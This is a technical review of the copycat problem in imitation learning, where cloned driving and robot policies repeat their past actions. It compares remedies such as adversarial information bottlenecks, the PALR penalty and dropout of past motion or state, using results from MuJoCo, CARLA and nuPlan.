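# Stopping imitation-learned policies from copying their past actions: adversarial bottlenecks, dropout, keyframe weighting and ensembles

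## How an imitation policy learns to repeat its last action

Imitation learning uses recordings of an expert to train a *policy* for controlling a robot, vehicle or simulated body. A policy is a function that takes in an observation, such as a camera image, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle. The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes as learning a policy from demonstrated pairs of observation and action. A well-known fault of cloned policies is that they often learn to repeat their own last action and stop responding to the scene when the observation includes several past frames as well as the present one. Such a policy scores very well on recorded data but fails when it has to drive, walk or fly.

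This long-known fault still occurs. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a drone policy on about 5.5 million frames of an expert program flying through simulated forests. On expert frames kept out of training, the policy's median velocity error was 0.02 metres per second. But it failed all 60 of its test missions because it was copying the last velocity command, which was one of its inputs. Research on this fault starts from the question of why a policy can predict expert actions so accurately and still fail when it is in control. Lee used one simulator and one training run per recipe, so the result is little evidence of how often such a collapse happens elsewhere.

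### Cloning and the missing past

Suppose a recording holds N moments, and at moment t the expert observed oₜ and chose the action aₜ. Cloning adjusts the policy π to make the average squared error as small as possible:

(1/N) Σₜ (π(oₜ) − aₜ)²

The training formula compares the policy with the expert only in situations that the expert got into. It does not measure whether the policy reaches its destination or avoids collisions. The same is true when researchers instead maximise the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's actions, as some do.

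*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) starts from partial observability, meaning that an observation leaves out part of the true state. One frame from a forward-facing camera does not show how fast the cars ahead are moving or whether a car is alongside. The obvious fix is to give the policy the last H observations, [oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …, oₜ₋H₊₁], so that it can work out what a single frame lacks. A *single-frame policy* has H = 1 (BC-SO in the papers), and a *history policy* has H of two or more (BC-OH).

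Several groups had reported that using a single frame (H = 1) worked best once the policy was in control. This was unexpected, because a learner given more frames can always ignore the extra ones.

### The car at the traffic light

Wen and colleagues explain this with the example of a car that waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. If 0 means brake and 1 means throttle, the expert's labels are 0, 0, 0, …, 0, 1, 1, …, 1. At ten camera frames a second, a thirty-second wait followed by ten seconds of driving would give 400 labels that change only once.

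The rule "do what the expert did one frame ago" correctly predicts the expert's action on 398 of the 399 frames that have a predecessor. A policy that responds to the light but misreads its colour on one frame in fifty makes about eight errors. The copying rule therefore scores better under cloning, although only the policy that responds to the light could drive the car.

When the copying rule drives the car, there is no longer an expert to press the throttle. The last action is now the rule's own, which was to brake, so it keeps braking and the car never moves. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, found the same pattern in recorded driving from a simulator. They call the frame where the light changes a *changepoint*, or keyframe, meaning a frame at which the expert's earlier actions do not predict the next one. The rule's only error on the expert's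 recording is at this frame. The *copycat shortcut* is predicting the next action from the previous one when it should depend on the scene.

Copying the last action works on held-out demonstrations as well as on the training data, because both come from the same steady expert. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and does badly on fresh data from the same source. In 2020 Wen and colleagues pointed out that a longer history improves the fit to held-out demonstrations even where the reward earned in the environment falls. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reprints an example from earlier work by Wang and others, who trained policies to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Two policies shared an architecture, but one also received the car's past path. That policy had the better held-out perplexity (0.834 against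 0.989, where lower is better), yet when driving it covered little more than half the distance, with about twice the interventions and collisions. The collision counts have a wide spread, so the ratios are rough. A developer who picks the model with the lowest validation error may well be picking one that copies its past actions.

A policy can learn to repeat its last action even when past actions are not among its inputs. Two successive camera frames show how far a car moved and which way it turned, and two successive sets of joint positions give the speed of each joint in a robot. A network that receives either pair can infer roughly what the last action was, so removing past actions from the inputs does little to prevent copying.

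### When copying arises

Wen and colleagues state two conditions for the problem in history policies:

- the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time;
- past actions are easy to recover from the observation history.

Under the first condition, copying the last action lowers the training error, and the second lets the policy infer that action from its input. A policy that receives only one still image usually can't infer its last action, so it doesn't learn to copy it, but it may also have too little information to act well.

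The idea was tested by training two-frame policies on six simulated robot tasks. In all six, the policy's next action was easier to predict from its previous actions than the expert's was, and the policies with the largest gaps tended to get the lowest reward relative to the expert. One simulated walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some simulated half-cheetahs never started moving. These results fit the hypothesis well, but they are correlational and cover only six tasks.

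Copying also varies in degree, so a policy that improves when given history may still be copying its past actions. In five of the six tasks, the history policy beat the single-frame policy but still fell well short of the expert.

### Three names

Papers use three names for this problem and do not always distinguish them. The broadest is *causal confusion*. De Haan and colleagues illustrate it with a driving policy whose camera image includes the dashboard, where an indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the indicator is on, which it can do from the current image alone, without a history of past observations. They call such an input a *nuisance variable*, one that is correlated with the expert's action in the data but does not cause it. The correlation no longer holds once the policy is driving.

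The *copycat problem*, a term from the 2020 paper by Wen and colleagues, is the case in which the nuisance variable is the previous action. Its driving form is the *inertia problem*, in which a car that has stopped stays stopped. That name comes from *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019). The 2021 paper by Wen and colleagues treats inertia as a special case of copying. This is slightly imprecise, because Codevilla's policy received one image and the car's current speed but no past frames, so a speed of zero substituted for a remembered brake command.

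### Early reports

Engineers recognised this problem well before it had a name. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), a report to DARPA, the US defence research agency, describes a half-metre radio-controlled truck that learned to avoid obstacles from a human operator's steering. The team had planned to give its network two consecutive frames to convey some sense of motion, but dropped the plan because the frames would also show which way the operator was already turning. A good approximation of the correct steering would then be "hidden in the input". A year later, LeCun, Muller and colleagues repeated the argument for the same truck in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* and predicted that a multi-frame version "would simply turn in circles". They based this prediction on the smoothness of the steering data;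 the truck itself drove on single frames.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving company Waymo trained a network on 30 million examples of real driving. The network received a drawn top-down view of the road, with the car's past positions shown as a trail of dots. They warned that such a network can "cheat" by extending the trail. For example, it may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail already shows the car slowing down, in which case it won't start to slow down when it drives by itself.

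Codevilla and colleagues then measured the effect in simulation. In their recordings, a car standing at a red light nearly always stays still in the next frame, so low speed becomes a cue for not accelerating. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the episodes that failed because the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of data. They attribute this to the makeup of the recordings, because extra hours add ordinary driving faster than they add variety. Collecting more of the same kind of data is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

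### Recorded scores and real control

The two kinds of test that disagree here are called open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. In *open-loop evaluation*, the model is tested on fixed recorded scenarios, and its actions have no effect on what comes next (*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). In *closed-loop evaluation*, the policy acts and the world responds. Closed-loop tests are slow and noisy, so open-loop scores remain popular. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that error measured against a logged path often doesn't show whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes.

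Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop scores across published driving systems. Distance from the recorded path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score. The correlation should be negative, since a smaller distance is better, but with seven systems a value this small is indistinguishable from chance. Newer open-loop scores, which check for collisions and progress along the route, reached 0.90 across eight systems. Open-loop testing can therefore be useful, but agreement with the expert's path is a weak guide to closed-loop driving, and a copycat policy is good at matching that path.

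Behind the disagreement lies *covariate shift*, the difference between the situations in the expert's data and those the policy brings about when it acts. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account. A policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations, where others follow. They cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen that is very close to copying. A predictor receives the previous correct output during training, and its own previous output afterwards. The expected number of mistakes is then

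T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

With an error rate of 1% and a sequence of 100 steps, this comes to about 29 mistakes, compared with the one expected from the held-out error.

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. It first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. Then the policy acts, the expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action, and these examples are added to the data for the next round of training. In the traffic light example, DAgger would add frames of a car still standing at a green light, labelled "throttle". The method requires an expert who is available to provide these labels.

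Two testbeds recur in the literature, MuJoCo and CARLA NoCrash. The MuJoCo tasks are simulated robot-control problems, such as Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, scored by total reward per episode. In 2020, Wen and colleagues made them partially observable by supplying joint positions but hiding velocities and external forces; the 2021 paper used rendered images on three of them. Codevilla and colleagues introduced CARLA NoCrash, a set of routes in the CARLA driving simulator with empty, regular or dense traffic. It reserves one of two towns and two of six weather conditions for testing. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision, so a car that never pulls away fails by running out of time. Running a red light alone does not count as a failure. Many of the policies tested on NoCrash were trained on CARLA100, a hundred hours of driving by a program with access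 to the simulator's internal state.

### Where the fault might lie

Researchers mostly agree on the symptom but much less on the cause, and each remedy follows from a view of the cause. In 2020, Wen and colleagues argued that the network's internal representation carries more information about the previous action than it needs to predict the next one, and that training should remove the excess. Bansal and colleagues attribute the problem to the inputs, so they hide the trail of past positions in half of the training examples. In 2021, Wen and colleagues attributed it to the weighting of the data and proposed giving errors at changepoints more weight, because changepoints are so rare that a policy can get every one of them wrong with almost no increase in its training loss.

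Another group of methods replaces the single model with a combination of policies that receive different inputs. The causal-graph policies of de Haan and colleagues are an early, related approach.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. They argue that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments can see every relevant variable, so there is no hidden common cause. They attribute the failure to covariate shift in a feedback loop: the policy brakes by mistake, the mistake becomes an input, and the policy keeps braking. On this view, the policy needs feedback from its own behaviour, which reworking the recordings can't fully supply in the hardest cases.

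The last diagnosis, by contrast, is that policies make too little use of their past. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *BPP* that the best-performing robot policies typically still act on the current observation alone. This keeps them from copying past actions, but it also rules out tasks in which the robot must remember what it has already done, such as searching a room or counting spoonfuls of sugar. One remedy discussed in *BPP*, past-token prediction, trains a policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones. It therefore trains the network to keep the information that the 2020 adversarial method tries to remove.

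## Erasing the past action from the policy's internal representation

In 2020, Wen and colleagues traced the copying to the internal summary that a history policy makes of the last few frames and uses to choose an action. If the summary contains the previous action, the rest of the network can repeat that action. They therefore removed the previous action from the summary during training. The recordings list what the expert did at every moment, so the training program has a label for what to remove.

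### Encoder, decoder and adversary

The method divides the policy into an *encoder* E, which turns the observation history into a list of numbers called the *embedding* eₜ, and a *decoder* F, which turns the embedding into an action. Plain cloning trains both together to reduce the action error. Wen and colleagues add a third network, the *adversary* D, which predicts the previous action aₜ₋₁. Each training step adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this prediction worse, then adjusts the adversary to make it better. If even a well-trained adversary can't recover the previous action from the embedding, the decoder can't copy it. The finished policy contains only the encoder and decoder.

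In the simplest version, the adversary receives only the embedding, and the encoder maximises H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ), the uncertainty about the previous action given the embedding. Copying is only a useful shortcut where successive actions are nearly the same, and there any embedding that yields the right action also reveals most of the previous one. The encoder can therefore remove information about the previous action only by making the policy worse at predicting the current one.

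### Conditioning on the correct action

The harm can be large even when the encoder is perfect. Suppose actions have mean zero and variance 1, successive actions have a correlation of 0.95, and the embedding is exactly the correct action aₜ. A linear prediction of aₜ₋₁ from this embedding explains 0.95², or about 90%, of its variance. The adversary's squared error is then about 0.10, compared with 1 for an embedding that contains no information. By this measure, the ideal embedding is almost as bad as an exact copy of the past action, which would give an error of 0.

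Wen and colleagues fix this with a *target-conditioned adversary*, which receives the correct current action as an additional input. The encoder now maximises H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ). An embedding equal to aₜ gives the adversary no new information, so the adversary's error stays at 0.10, the same as with an empty embedding. The error falls only if the embedding contains information about the previous action that the current action doesn't reveal, so the encoder is trained to remove only that information. The policy doesn't need the extra input at deployment because the adversary is used only during training.

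The table below gives the training loss for three possible embeddings in this example. The loss is the squared error of the action minus twice the squared error of the adversary, and lower is better. Wen and colleagues used the same weight of two.

| Content of the embedding | Plain cloning | Adversary given eₜ only | Adversary given eₜ and aₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.81 |
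| The correct action | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| The previous action | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the plain adversary, the empty embedding scores best of the three, so training favours a policy whose embedding carries no information. With conditioning, the embedding of the correct action scores best. Conditioning also makes it easier for a policy that uses the scene to score better than copying. Its squared error must be below 0.10 under plain cloning but can be as high as 0.29 under the conditioned loss, provided that its embedding carries no extra information about the past. The higher threshold matters because using the scene is hard, and a policy does it poorly early in training.

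With real networks on the Hopper task, which uses a simulated one-legged robot, the policy's squared error on held-out expert actions was 0.0009 under plain cloning, 0.0146 with the plain adversary and 0.0095 with the conditioned one. Conditioning preserved more useful information, as intended, but the error was still about ten times that of plain cloning.

### The information bottleneck

The adversary targets a single quantity, the previous action. Wen and colleagues add an *information bottleneck*, which makes all information in the embedding costly, whatever it is about. The encoder no longer outputs the embedding directly. It outputs a mean μₜ and a spread σₜ for each number in the embedding, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution that these define. A penalty then measures how far this distribution lies from a standard normal distribution, which is the same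 for every input and so carries no information. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single number is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero for a number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about 2.3 for a number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Because precision is penalized, the encoder does best to be precise only about things that improve the action.

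The full objective is

min over E and F, max over D: 𝔼[ℒ(F(eₜ), aₜ)] + λ·KL(N(μₜ, σₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α·ℒ(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

Here ℒ is the squared error. The term in F is the ordinary cloning loss, the KL term imposes the bottleneck, and the term in D is the adversary's error in predicting the previous action. Because that error is subtracted, the encoder lowers the total by increasing it, while the adversary is trained to reduce it. The adversary receives the clean mean μₜ, and the decoder receives a noisy sample. Wen and colleagues set α to 2 and λ to 0.001 on every task.

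The formula shows one joint optimisation, but the team trained in two stages. They first trained the encoder against the adversary without the bottleneck, then started from that encoder and trained the bottleneck and decoder on the cloning and KL terms. They also had to tune the adversary's learning rate for individual tasks and, on four of the six, add noise to the embedding to keep training stable.

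### Results on six simulated robots

The test used the six MuJoCo tasks, and each policy received two frames of joint positions. The demonstrations came from experts that the team had trained by reinforcement learning with access to the full state. They contained 1,000 steps for Ant, Reacher and HalfCheetah, 20,000 for Hopper and Walker2d, and 200,000 for Humanoid. Each action lasted one simulator step, so successive actions were very similar. The table gives the mean reward per episode over five training runs with different random seeds. Rewards on Reacher are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

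| Method | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2348 | 1780 | 4963 | −10 | 2428 | 1336 |
| Single-frame policy | 1300 | 275 | 587 | −79 | 363 | −38 |
| History policy | 1750 | 293 | 565 | −64 | 592 | 820 |
| History policy with input dropout | 830 | 223 | 577 | −80 | 283 | 406 |
| Full method | 2150 | 1086 | 671 | −54 | 1296 | 1250 |
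| … without the adversary | 2030 | 473 | 638 | −70 | 962 | 1260 |
| … without conditioning | 1629 | 322 | 607 | −55 | 1310 | 795 |
| … without the bottleneck | 1970 | 683 | 696 | −57 | 929 | 1260 |
| Causal graphs (de Haan and colleagues) | – | 145 | – | −68 | 474 | 714 |
| DAgger, 100 expert labels* | 2090 | 978 | 688 | −52 | 701 | 1080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert labels* | 2240 | 1120 | 812 | −15 | 2170 | 1270 |

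*On Humanoid, 100,000 and 500,000 labels.

The reward more than tripled on Hopper and more than doubled on Walker2d. The method closed about 83% of the gap between the plain history policy and the expert on HalfCheetah, 53% on Hopper and 38% on Walker2d, but only 2% on Humanoid. DAgger also fell far short on Humanoid, even with half a million expert labels, so copying is probably not the main obstacle on that task. The gains on Hopper and Walker2d were much larger than the standard deviations across runs, which were 262 and 288 respectively.

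On all six tasks, the new policy had a higher error on held-out demonstrations than the plain history policy. On Walker2d, the error rose from 0.0136 to 0.0229, while the reward doubled.

Among methods that learn from recordings alone, no other came close to the adversarial method on Hopper or Walker2d. Dropping past frames at random during training gave a lower reward than plain cloning on five of the six tasks. A recurrent network, whose limited memory is also a bottleneck, did no better than stacked frames on most tasks. The causal-graph method did poorly even though it could also interact with the simulator, but Wen and colleagues allowed it only 100 interactions. One of the paper's conference reviewers found that limit suspicious and suggested that a larger allowance might have reversed the order. DAgger, a more informative comparison, was about level with the adversarial method on most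 tasks with 100 expert labels, and well ahead on Walker2d and Reacher with 1,000.

The ablations support the argument for conditioning on some tasks. Without it, the method scored below plain cloning on Ant and HalfCheetah and lost nearly all of its gain on Hopper, but removing it made no difference on Walker2d and Reacher. The bottleneck is harder to judge. Without any adversary, it achieved the full gain on HalfCheetah and most of it on Ant, while on Hopper the two together did far better than either alone. These results suggest that on some tasks a general pressure to discard information is enough, without targeting the previous action specifically. This reading differs slightly from that of a reviewer, who called the bottleneck ad hoc and unconnected to the paper's main claim.

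The same reviewer doubted that the predictability of a cloned policy's actions was evidence of copying. The reviewer pointed out that cloning averages over noise in the expert's actions, so a cloned policy would act more smoothly whether or not it copied its past actions. This objection affects the explanation for the rewards but not the rewards themselves.

On joint positions, the adversary held up well against a simpler, later method from an overlapping team, which weights changepoints more heavily. Wen and colleagues compared the two on three of these tasks in their 2021 paper on the newer method. The adversary scored higher rewards on Hopper (1086 against 641) and HalfCheetah (1250 against 1023). It scored lower on Walker2d (1296 against 1460), but the gap was smaller than the spread between its own runs.

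### The trouble with images

A driving policy has to work from camera images rather than short lists of joint positions. Wen and colleagues conceded in 2020 that "the improvement in image-based experiments is not significant yet". Their supplement included a test on Walker2d from rendered images, but one reviewer saw no clear difference from plain cloning and noted that the team had not trained the policy end to end from pixels.

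The usual explanation for the method's poor results on images is that adversarial training is unsuited to them. Wen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the method "scales poorly" to images because it relies on adversarial training. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, agree that adversarial training can't handle such a large and complex input, and found that the adversarial method did worse than a plain history policy in their own image and driving tests. They pursue the same aim without an adversary, by training part of the network to predict the change in action. Neither team ran an experiment that isolates adversarial training as the cause, though the explanation is plausible because such training was already delicate on joint positions. Both show that the method does badly on images, but that could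 also happen if, for example, the bottleneck removed visual detail that the policy needed.

### A penalty without an adversary

If adversarial training is the weak point, the natural remedy is to keep the goal and measure the leaked information another way. *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) does this. It defines the goal as conditional independence, meaning that once the correct action is given, the embedding contains no further information about the previous one. The paper proves that if this holds for the embedding, it also holds for the action that the policy computes from it.

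Their analysis also shows what the conditioned adversary was doing. The information that the embedding holds about the previous action, beyond what the current action reveals, is

I(aₜ₋₁; eₜ | aₜ) = H(aₜ₋₁ | aₜ) − H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

H(aₜ₋₁ | aₜ) depends only on the recordings, so training can't change it. Reducing the leak therefore means raising H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ), which is the purpose of the adversarial training. This entropy can't be computed directly, so the method estimates it from the adversary's error. A badly trained adversary guesses poorly, which makes the estimate too high, so an embedding that still reveals the past action can seem not to. This is why the method needs an inner loop to keep the adversary well trained.

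Seo and colleagues replace the adversary with a formula, the Hilbert–Schmidt Conditional Independence Criterion (HSCIC). It rests on a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two data points are, in this case close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points. By averaging kernel functions, one can represent a whole probability distribution as a single point μ in a space of functions. For a given current action a, and with a′ as the previous action, the criterion is

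HSCIC(e, a′ | a) = ‖μ(e, a′ | a) − μ(e | a) ⊗ μ(a′ | a)‖²

μ(e, a′ | a) represents how embeddings and previous actions occur together given the current action, and the product μ(e | a) ⊗ μ(a′ | a) represents how they would if they were unrelated. With a suitable kernel, the average distance between the two is zero only if embeddings and previous actions are independent given the current action. The program estimates this distance from each batch of 1,024 examples by matrix algebra, multiplies it by a weight α and adds it to the cloning loss, without an additional network or adversarial training. Seo and colleagues call the method Past Action Leakage Regularization (PALR).

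They tested it on four MuJoCo tasks with two or four frames of history and 30,000 recorded steps from D4RL, a public collection of demonstrations. They also reran the 2020 adversary on the same data. Each score below is an average over five seeds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Frames | Plain cloning | 2020 adversary | PALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 42.0 |
| Hopper | 4 | 47.7 | 36.9 | 58.4 |
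| Walker2d | 2 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 79.8 |
| Walker2d | 4 | 63.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 79.1 |
| Ant | 2 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| Ant | 4 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 64.6 |

PALR gained roughly 10 to 27 points over plain cloning on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and little or nothing on Ant. On HalfCheetah, the policy saw several velocities and missed four joint angles because of an error in the simulator's documentation. Penalising the policy's action instead of its embedding gave lower average scores in seven of the eight settings. Seo and colleagues also applied the penalty to a Decision Transformer, a larger sequence model. Its average scores rose on the three tasks they tried, but by amounts close to the statistical error.

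The adversary's results are hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, where its largest relative gain was on Hopper. In Seo and colleagues' tests, it scored below plain cloning on Hopper with either length of history. The bottleneck alone beat plain cloning on five of six tasks in 2020 but gave no consistent gain in these tests. The two papers used different demonstrations and settings. Seo and colleagues tried adversary weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and mostly settled on 0.1, whereas the original used 2. The method is also delicate, so a rerun by researchers with a competing method may understate how well it works. Residual prediction, which did well in the tests by Chuang and colleagues, scored below plain cloning in every setting here. The safest reading is that the adversary can work on joint positions but doesn't do so reliably.

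PALR's weight α is hard to tune. Seo and colleagues chose it for each task by running the trained policies in the simulator and keeping the value with the best score, but learning from recordings alone is supposed to avoid such trials. They acknowledge that all the methods they compared are sensitive to this weight and that they know of no good way to set it from recordings. Measuring leakage isn't enough to choose α either, because the value that removes the most leakage doesn't necessarily produce the best driving.

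Their evidence also doesn't establish that leakage causes the failures. Across policies trained on 1,000 to 100,000 steps, the measured dependence on the previous action correlated with the score at −0.81. But policies trained on less data leak more and perform worse, so a shortage of data could explain both. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the driving tests of Codevilla and colleagues, where failures from standing still became more common as the data grew.

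Seo and colleagues report one encouraging result on images. In a lane-following task in CARLA, with three frames of history and only 1,000 recorded steps, PALR scored 72.9 and plain cloning 52.5. A pretrained image network with fixed weights had already reduced each frame to a list of features, so the penalty didn't train the vision part of the policy. The result therefore doesn't show that the penalty works when a network learns vision and driving together. In a second CARLA task, driving through a town, no method achieved a meaningful score. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, in which about 60,000 of 100,000 examples pair identical observations with different actions.

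That failure relates to both penalties' assumption that the observation history contains enough information to determine the correct action. When it doesn't, the best guess may have to rely on the expert's previous action, and penalizing that information then makes the guess worse.

### Later use

Recent papers on the copycat problem cite these penalties but tend to use other remedies. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, list PALR among the known remedies for driving planners. They object that such remedies are often tested on the original recordings, where the future path follows closely from the past one, and use reinforcement learning instead. Lee cites the 2020 paper for its description of the problem, but the drone training recipes follow keyframe weighting and input dropout. *MOON* (2026), on robots that navigate by spoken or written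 instructions, mentions removing previous-action information as one option, but its own method leaves the trained policy unchanged and clears the history when an alarm indicates that the robot has gone off course.

*CLAW* (2026) still uses the adversarial idea in a neighbouring field, training world models, which predict what a robot will observe next. It infers a compact code for the action between two observations. An adversary tries to predict the future observation from this code alone, and *CLAW* penalises codes that let it succeed. This has much the same problem as the unconditioned adversary of 2020. If a robot takes commands as absolute joint positions, the action itself fixes where the arm will be, so any accurate code helps to predict the future observation. The penalty may therefore remove information about the action along with the leaked information about the future. *CLAW* reports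 no such loss in its tests, but these didn't include cases where the robot controls the whole scene.

Erasure also requires the designer to know in advance which variable to erase. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) observes that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and that no one has shown any of these fixes to transfer to another form. Erasure would fail on the paper's own problem, in which a small network learns to correct a robot's existing policy. The network's training label is the operator's action minus the action that the existing policy proposed. The proposed action is therefore both a shortcut and part of the right answer, so a network stripped of it could not fit the label.

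## Withholding past motion and speed during training

Erasing the previous action from a network's internal representation takes a second network or a penalty that is hard to tune. Changing the input is easier. If a policy often has to predict the expert's action without the car's past path or speed, it has to learn what else in the scene determines that action. Standard *dropout* sets randomly chosen values in a network to zero during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Most versions of this idea adapt dropout by having the designer choose which input to drop.

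### ChauffeurNet's past-motion dropout

ChauffeurNet, the network that Bansal and colleagues trained, took top-down drawings as input instead of camera images. A separate perception system produced these drawings from laser and camera data, and they covered an area 80 metres square. They showed the road, the planned route, traffic lights, other road users and the trail of the car's past positions. The trail could cover the past eight seconds, while the record of lights and road users covered only one.

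In half of the training examples, the trail contained only the current position. The car always sits at the same point in the drawing, so this single dot carries no information. The network then had to predict the expert's braking from its causes in the other drawings. The car's own motion is in a separate drawing, so hiding it does not hide the movement of other vehicles.

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues compared five versions of the network, replaying each scene until the trail of past positions was full and then letting the network drive. The simplest version was cloning with past-motion dropout. The others added artificial disturbances to the car's path, penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and a weaker imitation term. All five did well in 20 stop-sign and 20 red-light scenarios. But the simplest version hit a parked car in about half of its 20 trials, sometimes got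 stuck behind it, and never recovered when it started away from the centre of the lane. The fullest version recovered every time. It also behaved correctly in 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign drawn in, so it was responding to the sign. This version then drove a real car and handled stop signs and turns, but the paper gives no distances or intervention counts.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of dropout, because all five versions used it. The team had also removed long stops from the recordings, and those are the examples most likely to teach a network to stay stopped. A network trained on the same data without dropout might have stopped at the signs too.

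### Why an ideal learner would still copy

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that dropout should work at all. Let x be the scene, h the past motion and p the share of examples in which h is hidden. Training then minimises

(1 − p)·𝔼[(π(x, h) − a)²] + p·𝔼[(π(x, ∅) − a)²]

where ∅ stands for missing history. A single dot looks nothing like an eight-second trail, so the input reveals which case applies. A network with unlimited capacity and data could therefore minimise the two terms separately. When history is present, its output would be the average expert action given x and h, which is also what plain cloning aims for. The dropout rate would make no difference as long as it stayed below 1. History is always present when the policy drives, so the policy would copy as before.

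In the traffic light example, the car brakes for 300 frames and drives for 100, and the policy misreads the light on one frame in fifty. When the trail is hidden, the policy does far better by following the light than by always braking, which would be wrong on a quarter of the frames. When the trail is visible, the policy can tell which 300 frames follow a braking frame. The light has turned green on only one of these and is still red on the other 299, but it looks green on about six of those 299. So when a stopped car's light looks green, it is still red about six times in seven, and the most accurate prediction is to keep braking. Hiding the trail in other training examples doesn't change this calculation.

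Any benefit must therefore come from the limits of real networks. The same weights process examples with and without history, so features learned when history is hidden, such as the colour of the light, are also available when it is shown. Under plain cloning, copying brings the error close to zero and leaves little training signal for learning those features. Limited capacity also makes it harder for the network to maintain separate rules for the two cases. These effects are plausible, but they depend on the network and the dropout rate and aren't guaranteed to be strong enough.

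### State dropout on nuPlan

In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison that ChauffeurNet lacks, using nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded city driving. Their planners received the map, the traffic lights and the tracked positions of other vehicles as lists of numbers, and produced a path for the next eight seconds. In closed-loop tests, the planner drove for 15 seconds while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements or reacted according to a simple driver model.

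The planner PlanTF has a *state dropout encoder*, which embeds the car's velocity, acceleration and steering angle separately and drops each embedding at random during training. An attention layer combines those that remain. The finished planner uses a dropout rate of 75%. If the drops are independent, all three values are present in only 1.6% of training examples, which makes the combination most useful for copying the rarest in training, although the planner always receives it when driving.

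The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on 280 randomly chosen scenarios.

| Information about the car's own state | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past path | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| … plus velocity and acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| … the same, with state dropout | 88.8 | 86.7 | 75.8 |
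| … plus velocity, acceleration and steering | 88.6 | 83.2 | 74.8 |
| … the same, with state dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 |

The planner with the past path had the best open-loop score and by far the worst closed-loop scores. Even without any history, a planner could still use current speed and steering as a shortcut. In one left turn, raising the steering input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians sent the planned path off the road. State dropout made the plans less sensitive to such changes and raised every closed-loop score in the table.

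It's less clear that dropout beats leaving the values out. With replayed traffic, the two dropout planners scored less than one point above the planner given only the vehicle's position and heading. With reactive traffic, one scored about a point higher and the other almost four points lower. Results on harder scenarios were similarly mixed. Cheng and colleagues report no spread across training runs, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. Dropout's clearest advantage over removal is in open-loop accuracy.

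An ideal learner would drive equally well at any dropout rate below 100%, so varying the rate tests the theory. With replayed traffic, rates of 25%, 50% and 75% gave scores of 81.7, 83.7 and 86.5, a trend that fits the explanation based on shared weights. However, the baseline is uncertain, because the paper reports a score without dropout of 77.3 in this comparison but 83.2 in the main one. Only the 75% rate clearly improves on 83.2.

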